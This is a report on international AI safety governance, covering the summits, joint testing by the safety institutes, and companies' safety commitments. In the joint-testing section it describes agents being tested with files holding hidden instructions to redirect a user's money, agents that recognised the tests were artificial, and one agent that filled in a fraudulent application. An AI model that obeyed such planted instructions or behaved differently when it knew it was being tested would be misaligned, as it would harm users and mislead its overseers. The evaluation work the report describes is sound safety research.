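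At that meeting the network presented its first guide to good practice for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not build. The guide covers how to choose a test that fits the question, record the settings that affect a score, and get the best performance a model can give. It is a visible result, two years later, of a plan by ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit to work on testing guidelines. The institutes also published short papers on open questions. The Canadian institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about how they work, but withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or break a safeguard.

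### Why three institutes got three different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024, before its formal launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. They chose public tests that were already too easy for such a model because they wanted to learn about the testing process. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores below.

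| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading test, score out of 100 | How it set up the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes had tried to run the maths test the same way. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on how much text the model could use to reason. A model that reaches the limit, or gives its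 answer in a form the program does not recognise, can be marked wrong on a problem it has solved. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to within a fraction of a point of the American one.

The reading test included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Here the American and British scores differed by more than nine points because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams had deliberately kept theirs basic. Basic instructions better show what an ordinary user will get from the model. Careful instructions better show what a determined user could get, which usually matters more for dangerous abilities.

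Such differences between institutes' scores are a serious problem for any promise that depends on a threshold. If a company had promised to add safeguards once a model scored 80 on the reading test, the American institute would have reported that the model had crossed the threshold, while the British and Singaporean institutes would have reported that it had not. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different set-ups, and agreeing on methods and recording them before a test begins.

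Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the members' second exercise, which also dealt with testing in different languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), published on 10 February, the opening day of the Paris summit, describes that exercise.

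### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise was the most ambitious. The members announced it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States did not take part, although the testers used an American version of one of the test sets.

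Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave two AI agents 156 tasks in English and translated into eight other languages, including Telugu, Kiswahili and Mandarin. The agents had simulated tools, such as an email program or a file reader, so that nothing they did could harm anyone. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere, or a list of messages to post that included a password.

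Native speakers then read what the agents had done and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. The larger agent, a model that users cannot download, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, downloadable agent passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversation instead of actions, were about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and topics, but think the drop may point to greater safety problems when models act on their own.

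The low pass rates overstate the danger, because the marking scheme measured competence as well as safety. On innocent tasks, an agent also failed if it refused to help or, in some cases, if it could not use its tools. Such failures occurred on around 30% of the innocent tasks in English. An agent could therefore get a poor safety score without doing anything harmful. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only for the larger agent, and no language was consistently safer than the others.

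Two other AI models marked the same attempts, as a test of whether AI could replace human markers. One model's marks differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The AI marks were usually more lenient. In one case, an agent received an order to move money out of stolen accounts, and both models classed the request as innocent. The humans also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

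Some agents recognised that the situation was artificial. One invented a person, filled in an application for an American social security number and then advised the user to use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". This is a small example of the problem Bengio's team describes, of models recognising tests. It makes the result harder to interpret, because the agent might have refused if it had taken the request as real.

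Britain led the part on hacking, in which its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on practice problems in computer security. Each model had ten attempts at each of 40 hard problems and 79 easier ones. The testers then changed one setting at a time, and the choice of problem set affected the scores most. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, whereas in the 2024 reading test the wording and set-up had changed scores by several points. So testers have no standard correction for converting one institute's score into another's.

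Chance also affected the results. On the easier set, one of the models solved 45 of the 79 problems on some attempts and failed them on others, so two institutes that tried each problem only once could honestly report opposite conclusions about whether the model had a given ability. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and changed little after that, so an institute with a limited budget can stop after about five.

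The testers normally let a model process 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) on each attempt. Doubling this allowance hardly improved one model's success rate, even though the model had used up the original allowance on 81% of its failed attempts at the hard problems. It had probably been working on hopeless approaches. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, hurt one model and left the other unaffected, possibly because the second had other settings that limited the variety.

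Other testers are best placed to use these results. Seah and colleagues label the models A to F instead of naming them, because they wanted to improve methods rather than rank products. That probably made cooperation easier, but it means nobody can use the exercise to check whether a particular company has kept its safety promises.

### Proposals from scientists outside government

Scientists who did not speak for governments made bolder proposals. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior researchers from China and the West meet, mostly in private, and end each meeting with a short public statement. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets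 on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the four conveners. In Venice that September, participants called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and for independent research on how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

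Ministers at Seoul came closest to adopting some of the Beijing red lines. Two months after the Beijing meeting, they listed AI abilities that could pose severe risks, including three that resemble the red lines: helping with chemical or biological weapons, deceiving human overseers and self-copying without permission. But the ministers did not credit the scientists, and some companies had already published policies on similar dangers, so the overlap may only show that all of them were reading the same research. The ministers also asked for thresholds, which are less strict than red lines. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement, although prominent Chinese scientists had signed the stricter one in Beijing.

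The other proposals had no visible effect on the summits. No summit text sets a share of spending for safety research, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains an agreement on emergencies.

More than 100 researchers from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025, with the host government's support, and on 8 May published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They included researchers from American laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Chinese institutions, such as Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies areas where rival companies and countries would gain from sharing results, because an accident at one could hurt them all.

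"Consensus" here means that the participants agreed on which questions deserve work. No government or company promised to fund this work, and there are no deadlines. The New Delhi Declaration, the only summit text since then, does not adopt such a research agenda. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites the consensus next to the second version of a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so the consensus has at least entered the literature on Chinese safety work.

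When these documents warn of the same dangers, they should not count as four independent opinions, because the same people were involved in several of them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped found the dialogues and took part in Singapore. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed the Beijing statement and were also senior advisers to the 2026 report. Some overlap is natural, since organisers want to invite eminent scientists.

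### What the summits can take credit for

The International AI Safety Report is the result most clearly attributable to the summits. Governments asked for it at Bletchley, Britain commissioned it within months, and ministers at Seoul set a deadline that the team met. The UN would probably have created its panel without the summits, since that came from a separate negotiation. But the panel published nothing until July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's interim version, and its members had to cover a much wider field. The summits therefore gave governments a detailed account of frontier risks earlier than they would otherwise have had one.

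The case for crediting the Seoul summit with the network is weaker. The network's members cite the Seoul Statement of Intent as their basis, and the statement probably helped bring in institutes with fewer resources. But Britain and the United States had already agreed on 1 April 2024, seven weeks before the summit, to hold at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The network's first exercise was such a test, with Singapore also taking part. Some joint testing would therefore have happened anyway, though perhaps without Kenya's fraud tasks or tests in Telugu. The Bletchley summit may deserve some credit for the bilateral agreement, because both countries announced their institutes around that time.

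The dialogues began before the first summit and did not depend on any government's promise. The timing of their first meeting suggests that the organisers hoped to influence the Bletchley summit, which may have given the dialogues an audience without being the reason they began. No summit requested the Singapore Consensus, but it built on Bengio's first report, which a summit had requested.

Both of the stronger cases now depend heavily on Britain. When the first full report came out, the UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, the British institute still shared that job with Bengio's institute in Montreal, and by then Britain was also coordinating the network.

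## Have companies kept the commitments they made at the summits?

The British government announced at Bletchley that leading developers had agreed to government testing of their models before release, but less was put in writing than the government announced. Companies promised much more at Seoul. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety frameworks they promised there, but critics accuse some of the best-known developers of weakening theirs. The companies that made promises at New Delhi have until the Geneva summit to publish their first results.

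### Testing before release

Rishi Sunak closed the Bletchley summit by announcing a "historic agreement" that governments and companies would work together to test models "before and after they are released" (UK government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2 November 2023). In the chair's statement of the same day, the UK government wrote more cautiously that ten companies and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of them committed to giving a specific model to a specific institute, or to doing so by a set point before release.

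In the same statement, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Eight of the ten companies are American, so under this wording the US government had a better claim than the UK government to test most of their models.

According to Politico, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute early access to their models by April 2024. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the companies' explanations in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without letting the institute test it first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that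 an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases.

The newsletter first said the companies had failed to keep a commitment. Readers pointed out that nobody could find such a commitment in writing. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, since none of them had denied to Politico that one existed. But the writer accepted that if there had been nothing beyond the session at Bletchley, the companies had not broken any agreement, and rewrote the opening paragraph. That conclusion seems right because, although the companies did not do what Sunak had announced, his announcement went beyond the published text.

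The AI Security Institute gave a more favourable account in 2024. It reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and said it had tested one frontier model before deployment. Both accounts could be true, since that model may have come from the one developer out of four that cooperated.

Access has since become more common, especially in the United States. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before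 public release. Meta and Amazon, which both took part in the Bletchley session, are not among the five companies that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted when it concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part.

Britain's access has been less secure. It was best in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement. The institute's testers had also recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six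 hours. They pass such findings to the companies so that the problems can be fixed. But developers do not tell the institute how they train and build their leading models, so it can study only the finished models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) interprets this to mean that developers could again give Britain early access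 without displeasing Washington, although they would still be free to refuse.

These refusals are hard to count as a breach of the Bletchley statement, because the companies did what their own government asked and the statement had left outside testing mainly to the country where a company develops its models. But they show how little the British institute can do when it loses access to models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The institute is not asking for such a power in its current work on good practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, it wrote that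 it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

### What companies signed at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are far more detailed than the Bletchley statement. The companies agreed to three outcomes, set out in eight numbered paragraphs. The table summarises the text as AGORA reproduces it.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks effectively | I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deploying it |
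| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close a model is |
| | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Have procedures for a model that reaches a threshold, and do not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below |
| | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
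| 3. Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out I to VI, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

The duty to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is in the introduction, not in any of the eight paragraphs. The companies agreed there to use the framework to show how they were meeting the commitments. The introduction also lists good practices that the companies agreed to follow, such as having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model files from theft, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do.

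Paragraph IV is the most demanding because it might require a company to abandon a model that was very expensive to train. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Home governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company can therefore set its thresholds high enough that it is unlikely to have to abandon a model. A note at the end of the text offers some protection against vague thresholds by stating that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed one.

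### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded in March 2025 which of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

| Position in March 2025 | First sixteen signatories | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something narrower or more general | IBM, Samsung Electronics | — |
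| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI without saying how it would manage severe risks. Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on a user's own device.

In December 2025 METR found that the same twelve companies had frameworks as in its previous count, so the companies that missed the Paris deadline had still not published one ten months later. Companies that already had frameworks were revising them, and METR updated its comparison to cover the new versions.

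All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the companies with no framework. DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have made safety commitments at home that resemble those made at Seoul, and the METR page lists a Carnegie article about them. DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, so its domestic commitments do not make up for the three signatories' missing frameworks.

The companies without frameworks knew what kind of models they built when they signed in 2024, and they accepted the publicity that came with promising to publish one. Some might reply that they do not make frontier models, but that is less convincing because they signed.

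The Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors AI companies, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check what each of the first sixteen signatories had published against each part of the promise. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly met every component (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The press release does not name those six, but six of the first sixteen also had no proper framework on METR's list, so they are probably the same companies.

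METR lists Meta and xAI as having published a framework, while the Midas Project names both among the ten companies that fell short. These findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, expressly declining to endorse its contents, and the Midas Project judged whether the document covered everything the company had promised. The Midas Project also found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for specifically addressing biological weapons and hacking.

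Judged by the deadline, ten of the first sixteen signatories did roughly what they had promised, a better result than governments achieved with their own thresholds. It is less clear how much of this was due to the Seoul commitments. Three of the ten already had safety policies, but several others, including Amazon, Microsoft and Naver, published theirs between the signing and the Paris summit or soon after it. The commitments probably influenced companies like these most. Their effect will be harder to see from now on, because some places, such as California, now legally require large developers to publish a framework.

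### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google would not tell Fortune whether the British or American institute had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

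Google published the model card 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, according to TIME. In that document, Google reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and that unnamed "third-party external testers" had taken part in the testing.

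In late August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatures, calls the model's release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI UK campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that it had given the model to UK AISI only after the public release.

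The dispute depends on a few phrases in the Seoul text. The letter quotes the promise in paragraph I to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told the news site TechCrunch in early April that the company had already run safety tests. If so, Google kept this part of the promise, because paragraph I requires a company to assess the risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then.

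Doshi also said that the model was an "experimental" release and that the model card would follow when it went into full production. The companies at Seoul had not defined deployment. The parliamentarians argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. They were plainly right, since Google had opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke. But this helps their case less than it seems to, because the commitment requires companies to assess the risks before deployment, and Google says it did.

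The duty to publish comes from paragraph VII, on "public transparency", and from the list of good practices, which includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. Neither sets a deadline. Google published the detailed test results more than a month after it released a powerful new model to the public. That is late by any ordinary standard, but Google could still argue that it had reported what it promised.

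Google also did not clearly break its commitment by waiting until after the release to involve the British institute. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", and the examples it gives of outside testers are independent evaluators, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google, which signed at Seoul, is an American company, so its home government is that of the United States, even though DeepMind's offices are in London.

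Paragraph VIII is a bigger problem for Google, and here the accusation looks fair. The words "if at all" allow a company to keep outsiders out of its testing, but it must still explain whether and how they take part. Google mentioned outside testers in April without naming them. It confirmed only in August, when TIME asked, that the British institute had received the model, and it named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google might say that paragraph VIII requires a general account of its process and not a list of names for each model. Even so, for five months nobody outside the company could tell from its public statements whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

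The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for each model who had tested it and when. The companies had left these terms out of their commitments at Seoul.

Other developers also released models this way, and the director of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind was close by. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it when the letter came out. Nolan (2025) writes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's.

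OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", because its o3 and o4-mini models outperformed it on many benchmarks. This defence works under Seoul's relative definition of frontier AI, which also lets a company deploy a new model very widely without having to publish a report, as long as it has a better one. Google could not have used the same argument for a model it was advertising as the best available.

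### Promises to pause

Whether companies would stop if a model became too dangerous matters more than late paperwork. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

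This finding calls for caution because the reviewers include prominent critics of the industry, such as Stuart Russell, and Axios quotes neither the old wording nor the new. Axios also does not say which companies weakened a promise and which eliminated one, although changing "will pause" to "may pause" is very different from deleting the sentence.

Axios does not quote any of the four companies on why they made the changes. Google had given a possible reason much earlier, in the version of its framework that it issued shortly before the Paris summit. It described its safeguards there as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that some would benefit society much less if only one developer used them, and that whether Google adopted them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised in its framework of the same month to protect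 its models against theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Both companies published these documents in time for the Seoul deadline, so some of the promises were conditional from the start.

Google's reason has some merit. If a cautious developer stops and its rivals carry on, one of them will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the cautious developer will have lost its influence over what happens next. But the joint commitment was supposed to reduce this problem. Sixteen companies, including most of the leading American developers, accepted paragraph IV on the same day, so each had some assurance that the others had promised to stop too. They lose that assurance if every company makes its promise depend on what the others do.

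The companies wrote in the Seoul text that their approaches to the three outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing. A company that changes its approach must publicly say so and explain why.

Suppose a developer's framework says that it will stop work on any model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, unless safeguards reliably prevent this. A year later it has such a model, and the safeguards are not reliable. If it releases the model anyway without changing the framework, it has broken paragraph IV. If it first raises the threshold so that only a model that can design an entirely new virus counts, it has probably complied with the text, as long as it publishes and explains the change. Paragraph II would also require it to explain how it chose the new threshold.

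It is harder to judge a developer that keeps the threshold but drops the promise to stop. The developer could point out that paragraph IV is one of the eight paragraphs describing approaches that may evolve. Critics could answer that the first outcome, managing risks effectively, still applies because only the approaches may change, and that the companies cited the state of the science as their reason for allowing changes. On that reading, a developer could drop a promise because new research showed that the danger was smaller than it had thought, but not because a rival was catching up.

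The critics' reading fits the purpose of the text better, but the wording also permits the developer's. It does not permit unannounced changes. To judge whether one of the four companies broke the Seoul commitments, readers can therefore look for a public notice of the revision and check what reasons it contains.

A company could also drop a promise to pause without contradicting what it signed at Seoul. The reviewers describe promises to pause when a system approached a threshold, while paragraph IV applies later, when safeguards can no longer keep the risk below that threshold. A developer that once promised the earlier pause and now promises only to stop at the threshold has become less cautious, but it still meets the Seoul standard. As long as a company remains a signatory, paragraph IV also remains its public promise, even if the company has removed similar language from its own framework.

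### The New Delhi commitments

The companies at New Delhi promised nothing about thresholds or pauses. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, in a session that lasted fifteen minutes according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The Asia Group lists eleven participants. Seven had also signed at Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). The list does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

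Fortune (2026) overstated the two promises when it called them "a pair of safety commitments". In the first, the companies agreed to develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the economy and to publish anonymised, combined figures on its use by the next summit. The Indian government hopes the figures will help policymakers understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, Global Government Forum reports. This economic research is useful, but it has little to do with severe risks.

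The second promise, to improve how companies test their systems in different languages and cultures, does bear on safety, because agents' pass rates varied between languages in the joint test led by Singapore. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise "a massive step forward" and credits years of work by researchers and campaigners.

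They also worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise", because the existing tests are poor. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of test questions. Companies often translate questions from English, which can miss what people in another country need to ask. For example, a health test written for Western users may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India. A developer could report good scores on translated tests in twenty languages and truthfully say that it had kept its promise, while learning little about how its model responds to a patient in Bihar.

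For this reason, Bhatia and her co-authors want independent researchers to do some of the testing, and companies to publish detailed results regularly. Some developers give outside researchers access, but the developers choose who gets it.

The companies have not yet missed a deadline, since the usage figures are due by the Geneva summit in June 2027 and the language tests have no due date. Some relevant work is already under way. Anthropic announced at the summit that it was developing tests suited to local needs with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha, which draws on the words patients use and how long they like answers to be. These projects are good examples of what the companies promised, but they are weak evidence that the promise had an effect,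 since Anthropic, at least, must have arranged its partnerships before announcing them at the summit.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a scheme started by the G7 in which developers describe their own practices. Unless outsiders run their own tests, the first evidence of whether companies kept their New Delhi promises will come from the companies themselves.

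## Why are summit commitments often vague?

Governments could have put a name, a date and a sum into most of their promises, and at Seoul they showed that they can set a date when they want to. There are four common explanations for why they usually don't. Governments may cut the text down to what all of them will accept. The science may be too unsettled for precise terms. Signatories may avoid any wording that an opponent could use against them. And each host starts again with its own agenda. These explanations predict different things, so they can be tested against the record.

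### Soft law

International lawyers call agreements like the summit texts soft law, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them that way. In the best-known account of the term, by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal and summarised by Koremenos (2014), soft law has weaker legal obligations, less precise wording and less delegation than hard law. Delegation means having a court or another third party interpret and apply the rules. The summit declarations are soft in all three ways, unlike a trade treaty with binding obligations, exact tariff rates and a panel to settle disputes.

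A commitment can be specific without being legally binding. The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit had no legal force, but it had a deadline. So the declarations' lack of legal force doesn't explain why they are vague. If anything, a government should find it easier to name a date when missing it breaks no law.

According to a legal scholar whom Koremenos cites, readers often take imprecise wording as a sign that the parties did not mean to bind themselves. A cautious government can therefore use vague wording as an extra precaution, so that nobody mistakes its promise for an obligation.

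Soft law is also normal in this field. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 AI documents that bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO issued between 2018 and 2025. The EU's AI Act is the only regulation among them. The collection also includes the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it, so it did not yet bind anyone.

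### What every government will accept

A summit declaration is issued in the name of the governments that endorse it, and a majority can't overrule one that objects. Diplomats negotiate the text for weeks beforehand and put brackets around the passages they can't agree on, according to Worldcrunch. A host who wants many signatures can delete a bracketed passage or soften it until the objecting government accepts it. After enough rounds, only passages that no government objects to remain. Jessica Galissaire, a policy researcher, told Euronews (2025) after the Paris summit that looking for "the smallest common denominator" among so many countries often produces a very weak statement.

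Paris is the best case for testing whether summits themselves weaken commitments, because someone leaked the draft. Transformer's *Leaked* printed the full text as of 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. It already had nothing on thresholds and no plan for following up earlier promises. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British safety institute, told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought that signing would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that if the US refused, Britain should consider refusing too. The governments adopted almost the same text, so the summit did little to weaken it.

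The Times reported on the first day that the United States had set three conditions, which according to RUSI were that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. This is a newspaper's account of private talks, but it fits what American officials have said in public. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism".

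The table compares the reported conditions with the Paris text and the text the United States endorsed a year later. The New Delhi column uses the revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which EU officials circulated nine days before the leaders met.

| Reported American condition | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No existential risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
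| No environmental impact of AI | Welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use and a discussion of AI and the environment | Mentions AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, as a reason to make it more efficient |
| No United Nations | Cites General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact | Not mentioned |
| American decision | Refused | Endorsed |

At Paris the French hosts met only one of the three conditions, and they may not have done so for the Americans' sake. Transformer points out that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had herself dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The hosts kept their wording on the environment and the UN, and lost the American signature. The statement therefore ended up closer to what France and most of its guests wanted to say than to what every country would accept, and safety was not a high priority for France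 and those guests. Some people outside government were glad. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the summit a missed opportunity overall but welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats.

The British refusal is harder to explain. The government's official complaint was, in effect, that the text was too vague, especially on national security. But a person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report. Downing Street denied following Washington, and a spokesperson said "This isn't about the US" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

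Britain's complaint about national security has a weakness too. A note at the top of the Paris statement, in the copy on Digital Watch, limits it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had hosted or co-hosted both earlier summits. In Britain's defence, a civilian chatbot that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons is still a security problem, and the Bletchley text covered such dangers while the Paris text did not.

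Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". If so, no edit could have persuaded both. More detail on governance and security might have satisfied Britain, but it would have annoyed the American vice-president, who had come to Paris to warn against excessive regulation. Cutting a text down does not help much when one of the governments objecting to it already thinks it leaves too much out.

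The explanation fits New Delhi better. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) mentions reports that the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" had worried the Americans at Paris. The New Delhi draft contains neither adjective, and it already had all ten uses of "voluntary". MeriTalk reported that the United States, the EU, China, Iran and Russia all endorsed the declaration. According to Brookings, Kratsios said in his speech at the same summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, so he would not have supported a declaration that contained much of it. But India had its own reasons for preferring to talk about access and development, so the Americans may have influenced the wording less than the table suggests.

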